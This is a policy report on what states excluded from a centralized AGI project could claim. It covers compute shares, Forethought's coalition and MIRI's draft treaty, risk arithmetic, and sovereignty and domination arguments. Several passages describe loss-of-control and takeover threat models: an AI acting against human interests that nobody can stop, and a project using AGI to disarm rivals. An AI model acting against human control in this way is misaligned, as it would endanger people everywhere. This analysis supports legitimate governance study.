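# Sovereignty and self-determination claims of states excluded from a centralized AGI project

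## Who would build AGI, who would be left out, and what they claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A few companies in the United States and China lead the race to build it. Some researchers have proposed replacing that race with a centralized AGI project, in which one state or a small group of states develops AGI and bars everyone else from doing so. An excluded state is any state that would have no decisive vote in such a project. By this definition, nearly every government would be excluded, including some that had helped pay for the project or supplied its chips. This report is about what those governments could fairly demand.

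How much an excluded state loses depends on whether superintelligence soon follows AGI. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, defines superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. Many leaders of the frontier laboratories, the companies with the most capable models, think it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, though Segal notes that other researchers are more sceptical. A state barred from building AGI loses an important industry if the sceptics are right, but it may lose any chance of catching up if they are wrong. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow.

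That conclusion holds only if followers can't copy the leader. Today they often can, through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), treats a world of fast progress and systems that can't be copied as one of four possible futures.

The word "superintelligence" has also become confusing. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reported that, by the White House's account, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official American statements, "SI" therefore usually means AI of every kind, not systems far more capable than people.

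### Three forms of centralization

Nobody has yet set up a centralized AGI project. The proposals take three forms, which differ in who decides.

In a US-only project, the American government would run or closely supervise a single effort, and other states would be customers at best. In a US-led coalition, allies would join and hold some votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes that Forethought describes as work in progress, models such a coalition on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. In that design, the United States would run the project day to day, other members would have real influence over a few decisions, and non-members would receive benefits. In a US-China arrangement, the two leading powers would develop AGI together, or separately under common rules, and jointly keep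 everyone else out.

Proposals also differ in how much outsiders would have to give up. Proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it, but one of the Forethought papers proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research. Under that narrower ban, an outsider could still build a powerful forecasting system, for example, but not a system that designs its own successor.

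The United States and China each have an international AI grouping, but neither is an AGI project. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. In November 2026 it signed a declaration on supply-chain security with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. China's own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, has 29 founding members.

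*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two leading powers had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They also planned a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November. After the two presidents met that month, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. These steps fall far short of a treaty that would close the field to third countries.

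### Where the computing power is

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, is the best single measure of who could build AGI. The most widely quoted figures come from a panel of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. For that year, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world.

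Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the same split in a dataset of about 500 machines. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025, but they believe the national shares are broadly representative. They also note that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because many owners rent out capacity remotely. A Brazilian firm, for example, can train a model on a machine in Virginia. But location is still the right thing to count for a state worried about exclusion, because the US government can order the machine's owner to switch it off.

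Model production is less lopsided than compute. According to the United Nations panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. China had about a third of the models with 15% of the compute. Private firms produced 91% of the total, so companies now make most decisions about access. A centralized project would transfer those decisions to governments. Countries that are behind can now hope to catch up or wait for prices to fall, but a centralized project would turn their lag into a prohibition.

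The cost of entry is high. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, Colossus, held 200,000 AI chips and cost about $7 billion in hardware. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if trends continue, the leading one in 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion and as much power as nine nuclear reactors supply. The supply chain also depends on companies outside the two leading countries. ASML, a European company, dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, an East Asian company, dominates the manufacture of those chips.

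### Four kinds of excluded state

Excluded states have little in common apart from their exclusion. They can be sorted into four overlapping groups: allies without a decisive vote, rivals, middle powers, and states with almost no compute. Japan, for instance, is both an ally and a middle power.

Allies stand to lose reliable access to advanced AI. In 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions, but Winter-Levy and his co-authors took the episode as a reminder that much of the world depends on the whims of one government. An ally that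 depends on US technology may also have to make concessions on other issues. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* says the United States used its technological dominance to demand changes in trade and regulation from Britain.

Exclusion would threaten a rival's security. China is the obvious example, because a US-only project or a US-led coalition would leave it facing an adversary with sole possession of AGI. The United States already restricts China's access to high-end chips, though it licenses some sales. Rivals have the least reason to accept exclusion, and China, with its 35 notable models, has more means to defy it than any other excluded state.

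A middle power hosts no frontier AI developer but has a market, supplies or influence that developers need. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and separates middle powers from frontier states by training compute. It treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with less compute than the frontier requires. Middle powers stand to lose bargaining power, much of which comes from being able to choose between two suppliers, the US and China. Kazakhstan joined the US-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and three weeks later became a founding member of China's AI organization in Shanghai. "Everyone is hedging," a former Kazakh diplomat said in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).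 Hedging works only while the suppliers compete, so a US-China arrangement would end it immediately. A great power might also end it by offering access to AI on exclusive terms in return for resources or manufacturing capacity, as AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes.

The largest group has almost no compute. Only 32 countries host the data centres that advanced AI development needs, according to University of Oxford research cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Most of the others could not build AGI now, but a ban would remove their option to build it later, perhaps with neighbours, and they would bear risks they had no part in creating. The United Nations panel judges the Global South (the developing states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI, because these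 states have fewer means of limiting the damage. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recounts a warning from the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, of a "Second Great Divergence", a gap between nations like the one that opened in the Industrial Revolution.

A state's position depends on the form that centralization takes. China would be the main rival of a US-led coalition but a founder of a joint US-China project. Japan might have a vote in the coalition, though hardly a decisive one, and would have no vote in the joint project. Kenya would be excluded in every case.

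### The legal principles

Excluded states can appeal to three principles of international law. Sovereign equality, the basis of the UN under Article 2(1) of its Charter, means that all states have the same basic rights regardless of their power. Non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters that each may decide for itself, such as its political and economic system. Self-determination, which appears in Article 1(2) of the Charter and Article 1 of both 1966 human rights covenants, is the right of a people to determine its political status and pursue its own development. This right belongs to peoples, and the states that invoke it do not always represent them well.

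These principles have not stopped states from agreeing to unequal terms. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids every other party to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the other parties got a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A treaty that reserved AGI for a few states would create a similar two-tier regime.

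### The four claims

What excluded states ask for comes down to four claims: to build, to have a say, to receive a share, and to remain independent.

The claim to build is a state's claim to develop AGI itself, alone or with partners. The European Council on Foreign Relations urges the EU to start a club of middle powers that would share the costs of frontier development. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates the cost for a group of allied democracies at roughly $500 billion over four years. That would buy two of the machines that Pilz and colleagues project for 2030 and leave some money for staff and electricity.

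Other governments want a say in decisions about AI that someone else builds. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from the European Union and 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and Kazakhstan, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked for mandatory safety testing with outside review, and for the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The United States and China did not sign, and The Tribune complained that the two had built "a private room for themselves".

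The claim to a share is a claim to benefit-sharing, which can mean receiving AI resources, access to AI systems, or part of the proceeds. Syed Akbaruddin, formerly India's permanent representative to the UN, suggested in the Hindustan Times that India seek subsidised compute and joint safety testing for the Global South. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which could serve the same purpose.

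Independence is the hardest of the four to define. A French government commission wrote in 2024 that the country's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty" (quoted in Srivastava and Bullock, 2024, *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*). Akbaruddin holds that sovereign AI means a state retains meaningful choices, and cannot mean that it makes every chip and model at home. On either view, a state can lose its independence without anyone harming it. When the US government restored foreign access to Mythos, its allies got the model back, but the government kept the power to withdraw it again. Philosophers call being subject to such a power "domination", even if no one uses it.

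A government can have one of these claims met without the others. Under Forethought's coalition, non-members would receive a broad share of the benefits but have no vote on what the project built or when it stopped. China's organization gives developing countries seats, but Akbaruddin doubts that a seat amounts to influence, and thinks the test is whether members can shape the organization's priorities or must endorse an agenda set in Beijing. A state that builds its own model may still depend on chips that a foreign government can stop selling to it.

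A state can sometimes gain independence without building its own model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The United Nations panel observes that the producer of such a model cannot revoke access to it. A state that runs one can keep the version it has, though it has no say in later versions. A centralized project would be unlikely to publish the weights of an AGI, since anyone who downloaded them would have the technology the project existed to withhold. States outside the project would then have to rely on access that it could cut off.

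## The case for a project run by a few states

Supporters of a closed project can accept that it would leave most governments dependent and still think it the best option available. The alternative they have in mind is a race among several companies and states to build a technology that none of them knows how to control.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human interests and nobody can stop it. If that happened with a superintelligence, people everywhere would be in danger, whichever country had built it. Each extra developer therefore adds a chance of disaster for the whole world, and competition makes each chance larger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival. The paper calls it "global Russian roulette" when several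 powers take that gamble.

A developer with no close competitor could also stop to check its work without being overtaken. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the design note for the coalition modelled on Intelsat, gives this as one of its main reasons for a monopoly, even a short one. Forethought thinks that pauses of just a few months could be hugely valuable, because AI may by then be doing the research. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a case in which automation speeds up AI development tenfold, so that a decade of progress takes a year. At that pace, a three-month pause would delay two and a half years' worth of progress. A monopolist could also put off the most dangerous uses and more easily protect its model weights from theft.

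The argument for a small membership is mainly about speed. If AGI is only a few years away, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late. Forethought concedes that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than its own proposed coalition and more likely to include China. But it doubts that a UN project is feasible, and thinks stalemate in the Security Council could paralyse it.

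### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's proposal for a coalition includes a draft treaty, though Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The coalition would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought leaves out China because it presumes the United States would refuse to include it, and leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. Other countries and very large companies could become ordinary members by buying shares and accepting the rules.

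The treaty would exclude few states entirely, but it would keep most out of the founding group, which has most of the power and includes no country from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Forethought admits that this membership is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population, but argues that nothing broader may be feasible and that the likely alternative is one country making every decision.

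Voting power would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. A further 10% would go to countries "in good standing", and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which values developers train into the AI, when it is deployed and whether its weights are released, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

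The founders' shares add up to 67%, just above two-thirds, so they can pass any decision if they agree. Everyone else combined can't pass or block anything without at least one founder. The United States can block any decision by itself.

The two-thirds rule may also restrain the United States less than it appears to. Companies can buy shares but can't vote them, and Forethought does not specify whether those shares still count towards the total. If neither they nor the shares reserved for non-members count, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes, exactly two-thirds, once companies had bought 12 of the 23 percentage points on sale. It would then be restrained only by the requirement that the other founders agree, which the draft treaty at the end of the note omits.

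Members would also ban training runs outside the project that use more than 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs during training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fiftieth of the limit. Anyone in a member state who wanted to exceed the limit would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors verify that the new model could not do much to automate AI research.

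A state that stays outside can still be in good standing if it has verifiably kept below the same limit and has not attacked a member, online or otherwise. In return, it gets:

- a share of the profits;
- paid access to whichever models the project decides to offer;
- the right to trade in AI products;
- a commitment that the project's AI will not be used to violate its sovereignty;
- a "fair share" of resources that AI makes newly valuable.

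The shares would be small. Forethought would divide half of the 10% equally among countries and the other half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, the equal half would give each about 0.026% of the project. India, with roughly 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% in all. The eight junior founders would average 1.9% each, though they would have to pay for it. Whether 10% is adequate payment for giving up AGI depends on how large the profits turn out to be.

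The draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips (Nvidia's H100 or better) only among the benefits of membership. A non-member that accepted every condition would therefore have to run its AI on older hardware or rent it from someone else. It would get money and access, but little of the independence that many governments want from AI.

Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade, and Forethought would ask suppliers outside the coalition to cut them off as well. The members decide who is in good standing and can turn away an applicant that is willing to pay and follow the rules. Both are major decisions, so they require two-thirds of the votes, but the state concerned cannot vote and the draft treaty provides no appeal.

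The founders get much better protection than the states outside the project, which are offered only a written promise. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold a piece of the encrypted weights, which nobody could decrypt without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought includes both safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project once it has AGI, so it evidently doesn't think a written promise would be enough for Britain or Japan.

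The treaty is an interim arrangement that members must replace by 2045 or within five years of developing AGI, whichever comes first. This gives outsiders a second chance to negotiate, but by then the project's members might need nothing that outsiders could offer, because the project intends to go on from AGI to superintelligence.

### MIRI's draft: a halt run by two powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the race rather than having a monopolist win it. The draft treaty, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, would ban building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. It sets up no AGI project, but it raises the same problem for excluded states, because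 two governments would decide what everyone else may do with AI. The ban might also end in a central project, since the MIRI researchers include a cautious, globally monitored effort to develop AI among the possible conditions for lifting it.

Article III creates an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, appoints the head of a technical body and can veto that body's decisions. It acts only by consensus, so each member can block the other. Other states could join later if the existing members agreed, and Scher and colleagues expect the candidates to be states with significant power or some control over AI development. Ordinary parties can propose amendments, but the Council can ignore them, and any it adopts take effect without anyone else's consent.

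Article IV bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's limit and a twentieth of what was used to train GPT-4. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. Reaching 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A Kenyan university with a cluster of that size could train small models freely, but it would need American and Chinese approval to train anything much larger. It could keep using existing AI, and the treaty encourages specialised systems for purposes such as medicine.

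These limits apply to the leading countries too. American and Chinese companies would have to stop training frontier models, and inspectors would monitor their data centres. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages of their plan. In this respect the draft is fairer than Forethought's treaty, whose members keep doing what they forbid others to do.

Enforcement is less equal. The Council must reach consensus to approve a surprise inspection of a suspected site or to find that a state has broken the agreement. The United States and China can therefore each block an inspection of their own territory, which no other party can do. They would still watch each other through their intelligence services, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both of them. Small states have no comparable way to check on the two powers.

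A state that refuses to join fares much worse. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need authorization to sell it any other advanced chips. It could still rent monitored chips abroad, but the MIRI researchers suggest that the parties could end this too if necessary. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

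That presumption matters because of Article XII, on "protective actions". If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, any party may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if that state never signed the treaty. Force is supposed to be a last resort. The attacker must explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat has gone, and it may not take territory or change the regime. But outside the Security Council, the only body that reviews the attack is the Executive Council, and a finding against the United States or China would need that country's own vote.

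Article XV lets a state leave the treaty after a year's notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. South Korea, for instance, could not leave with its most advanced chip factories intact, and it would still be subject to protective actions afterward. Scher and colleagues defend these terms by arguing that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, including the citizens of the state that built it. If they are right, exempting states that never consented would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

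### Two narrower forms of exclusion

Other proposals would exclude fewer states and deny them less. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies jointly train frontier models in a public-private partnership. A separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would let a country import state-of-the-art chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. An outsider could therefore gain access to chips by passing laws and accepting audits, without joining the partnership. The agency would also be required to promote research, access and benefit-sharing. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, which is a problem if AGI arrives sooner.

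The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has the even narrower aim of keeping advanced chips and dangerous models from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Sellers would need a licence for each high-end chip, inspectors would check that chips were where they should be, and the chips could report their own location and shut down in the wrong country. Most states in the Global South would remain ordinary customers under this system, unless a great power came to regard them as pariahs.

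Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that a race is dangerous but reject a monopoly. They consider an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence and conclude that China would not wait for it to succeed. Satellites could see the facility, and missiles or hackers could disable it. They expect rivals to sabotage any such bid for dominance, and recommend that governments rely on this mutual threat to deter one another. The safety argument for a project run by a few states also assumes that excluded states will tolerate their exclusion, so the same objection applies to it.

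### Does one project mean less risk?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a global disaster. The chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one disaster. Replacing them with a single project that carries the same 5% risk would reduce the danger by more than three-quarters.

Now suppose that exclusion provokes one rival into starting a secret project, and that both projects then hurry, which doubles the risk of each to 10%. The chance of at least one disaster rises to 19%, which removes nearly all the benefit of centralizing. With two secret rivals, the chance is 27%, which is worse than in the open race.

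| Illustrative case | Risk per project | Total if risks are independent | Total if all projects fail together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open developers | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| One project, no rivals | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One project, one secret rival | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| One project, two secret rivals | 10% | 27% | 10% |

The last column drops the assumption that failures are independent. Developers use similar methods and may share blind spots, so if one can't control its AI, perhaps none can. In the extreme case, where all fail together or not at all, five developers are no more dangerous than one, and a monopoly that provokes a rival doubles the risk. The actual risk probably lies between the two columns. Assuming independence therefore favors the case for a monopoly, though its supporters could reply that some accidents come from one company's carelessness rather than shared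 methods.

The benefit of having fewer projects also depends on how risky each one is. If each project had a 90% chance of ending in disaster, cutting the number from five to one would reduce the total risk only from 99.999% to 90%. The MIRI researchers' estimate is much closer to 90% than to the 5% in the example, at least for superintelligence built with anything like present methods, so they want a halt and see little to gain from a more orderly race. The argument for fewer developers is strongest for people who think that AGI is dangerous but that a careful team would probably succeed.

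*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If so, an American-led monopoly might create the competitor it was meant to prevent. Forethought answers that outsiders must benefit from the arrangement. The shares, the market access and the invitation to China are meant to make stealing weights or racing in secret a worse deal than staying in good standing. But an outsider that fears for its survival may not be open to that kind of offer, because a 0.9% share is poor compensation for a rival's military supremacy.

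Supporters can also reply that another AGI project would be hard to keep secret. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000, but might miss clusters of fewer than 100. The equipment is also hard to get. Belfield notes that each of the controlled goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. These are good reasons to think a small state couldn't build AGI in secret today, but they are much weaker for China, which already has its own AI developers and is building its own supply of chips.

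### How long a lead would last

A monopoly requires a lead over other developers, and the current lead is short. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough estimates of the time needed to reach the frontier. They are about a year old, and the gap may have grown or shrunk since.

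Models with open weights make the lead harder to protect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The MIRI researchers accept that no treaty could now stop people from using these models. Their draft bans only large-scale further training.

Forethought hopes for a pause of about six months, so a single pause could use up the project's whole lead. The project might then have to either resume before it was ready or prevent its rivals from catching up. Forethought proposes to lengthen the lead by paying for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for being able to stop later. Whether this improves safety depends on whether the project actually stops.

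A better reply is that automated research would widen the gap. If progress became ten times faster for the leader alone, a six-month lead could come to equal five years of progress at the old pace. But a thief could erase that lead by stealing the model's weights. The lead would also grow this way only after the project had automated AI research, the stage at which Hendrycks and his co-authors think loss of control is most likely.

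Limits on training also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>26</sup> in about two years and 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six. A state could then obey Forethought's limit and still build a model as capable as those the limit now forbids. The project could respond by lowering the limit, as the draft treaty allows, but it would then have to inspect smaller and smaller computers in other countries. Or it could try to stop research that reduces the computation needed for training. The MIRI draft does this by having American and Chinese officials interview scientists and track where they work.

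A monopoly without coercion would probably last months. To make it last years, its members would have to deny chips to outsiders, police how outsiders use the chips they already have, and be ready to use force against a state that persisted. The MIRI researchers say this openly. Forethought's treaty relies on trade instead, but losing all AI-related trade would be a severe penalty in a world where AI does most of the work.

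Proponents also reply that the race would concentrate power anyway. Scher and colleagues warn that if a private company builds a controllable superintelligence first, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. Excluded states might well find that worse than a council of two governments, or than a coalition in which five other founders must agree before the United States can release or deploy the AI. Forethought makes a similar comparison to defend its short list of founders.

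The comparison shows that a small coalition can be better for outsiders than an American monopoly or an unregulated race, but not that the coalition has to be this small. Forethought picked its founders because they already share secrets or make parts for chips, and because a smaller group can agree faster. Those are reasons to begin with nine countries, but they don't explain why Brazil or India could not become a founder a year later, or why a state in good standing should have no vote on whether it keeps that status.

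## The objection from sovereignty and self-determination

An excluded government can object to a closed project on two grounds. It can complain that other states will hold overwhelming power over it (the complaint about power) or that those states forbid it to acquire the same power (the complaint about the ban).

An excluded state can object to another country's power or to a prohibition imposed on it, and either objection can arise without the other. If an American company reached superintelligence with no treaty in place, Kenya could object to American power, but it would not be under any prohibition. If the halt that the MIRI researchers propose worked, nobody would have a superintelligence, but Kenya would live under a prohibition controlled by two other governments.

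### The complaint about power

1. A people is self-determining only if no outsider can interfere in its affairs without its control.
2. A project that built superintelligence first could interfere in the affairs of any excluded state.
3. Excluded states would have no control over whether it did so.
4. Therefore, the peoples of excluded states would not be self-determining, even if the project never interfered.

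*Self-determination as non-domination* (Young, 2005) argues that noninterference, the usual standard for self-determination, isn't enough, because a strong state can, without interfering directly, set the conditions under which a weak one has to act. In Young's example, the United States seldom meddles in Mexico's internal politics, but American officials and companies still limit what a Mexican government can do because the two economies are intertwined and the American one is much stronger.

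The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination more exactly in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), where one agent dominates another in a choice if it can intentionally interfere without the other's permission or control. Interference can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving the person choosing. For Pettit, people are free only if they would be safe from interference even if the powerful turned against them.

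On Pettit's account, even a benevolent monopolist dominates. He imagines a colonial government that protects its subjects well from one another. They remain unfree because nothing compels the government to keep treating them well. Similarly, an AGI project that cured diseases and shared its profits would make excluded states healthier and richer, but they would keep those gains only as long as the project's members wished.

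Excluded states would probably also become more deferential. Pettit's test of a people's freedom is whether its representatives can talk straight to those of other countries, without the "mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". A government whose hospitals ran on the project's AI would hesitate to vote against the project's members at the UN.

Getachew (2019), in *Worldmaking after Empire*, finds that African and Caribbean leaders who won independence after the Second World War shared these philosophers' understanding of self-determination. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, Michael Manley of Jamaica and others thought that a new state would remain vulnerable to outside pressure unless international institutions protected it from domination.

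The premise seems to condemn the world as it is. If the United States already dominates Mexico, a closed project would only continue an old problem. Pettit accepts that the world falls far short of his ideal, but his definition allows for degrees of domination. An American government that invaded Mexico would face a war, lost trade and opposition at home. Domination is most complete when a state can interfere without penalty or resistance. The complaint is therefore most serious if AGI would bring its owners close to that extreme.

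### Could the first project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that a centralized AGI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, if superintelligence quickly followed AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar assume that developers can make an AI follow the instructions and values the developers choose. The project's governing board would then control its AGI and any systems the AGI designed.

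MacAskill and Hadshar think that in that position the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. It could give power back, for instance by publishing its model weights, but only if it chose to.

MacAskill and Hadshar call these examples speculative. They also describe a future in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. The outcome depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how well the project can manage without outside suppliers. If progress is slow, excluded states would be in a position closer to Mexico's today than to that of a conquered country.

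An AGI project run by a coalition of states is the most likely to become a world government, which is awkward for supporters of a coalition. A private company is the least likely, because its own government could take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other states could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment. Those threats would be weaker against a coalition, since it would be more powerful and could include the whole chip supply chain.

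MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition, because they think several governments are less likely than one to become an autocracy. In a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), a forum version of the same note, they suppose that each leader has a 20% chance of authoritarian ambitions. If four leaders would all have to share those ambitions, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The calculation assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent. It also leaves out the danger to states outside the coalition, which four democracies could dominate even if none of their leaders had authoritarian ambitions. Those states would have the fewest means of resisting the design that best protects members from one another.

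The note defends limited membership partly on grounds of moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, whereas going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. The eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar consider likely members have roughly 750 million inhabitants, about 9% of the world's population. Their calculation may be a fair measure of how varied the decision-makers' views would be, but it captures little of what the other 91% would lose by being excluded, which is whatever say they now have.

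They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the likely member countries, the figure was 31%. This is a reason to worry about giving every government an equal vote, though people's opinions about domestic politics are weak evidence of how their governments would vote on AGI. A reader of the forum version made the related point that nobody has tested elected governments in a situation where they could seize so much power so quickly.

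For states outside the project, Forethought recommends large benefits and credible reassurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. Benefits alone don't resolve the complaint about power, because they give outsiders no control. Reassurances help only if outsiders can enforce them. Giving India or the African Union some of the shutdown switches that Forethought reserves for founders would protect outsiders' independence more than larger benefits would, although each new holder could also use its switch for blackmail.

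Under Young's own remedy, those harmed by another group's actions have a right to negotiate with that group in a joint body where all have equal status. She would also give weaker members money and staff so that they could negotiate effectively. Excluded states would likewise have to negotiate if their own AI development endangered others.

### The complaint about the ban

1. States are equal in law, so one state cannot bind another without its consent.
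2. A state that has joined no treaty against building AGI has not consented to a ban.
3. To force a state to obey a rule that does not bind it violates its sovereignty.
4. Therefore, to enforce the ban on that state violates its sovereignty.

International law strongly supports the opening premise. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the United States argued that Nicaragua had armed itself excessively. The judges replied that international law contains no limit on a state's armaments except those it has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". If a state may build up its army without its neighbours' permission, it is hard to see why it would need their permission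 to train an AI.

Two UN General Assembly resolutions support the objection. Resolution 1514 of 1960 declares that all peoples have a right to self-determination and condemns their subjection to alien domination. AAIHS's *The Impossibility of Black Sovereignty*, an essay on Getachew's book, describes it as a legal barrier against domination. Resolution 2625 of 1970 declares that no state may use economic, political or other measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Such resolutions are not binding in themselves, but in the Nicaragua case the judges treated states' acceptance of Resolution 2625 as evidence of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

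Neither resolution creates a right to any particular technology. A people can pursue its development without AGI, just as most countries pursue theirs without nuclear weapons. An excluded state has a stronger case under the resolutions when it complains of coercion than when it claims to need AGI for its development.

Srivastava and Bullock distinguish sovereignty over AI, which states seek by controlling the infrastructure, from sovereignty through AI, which they seek by using it to govern well. A ban takes away much of a state's sovereignty over AI. It need not take away sovereignty through AI if the project supplies reliable access, though the state would then depend on the project to perform its own functions.

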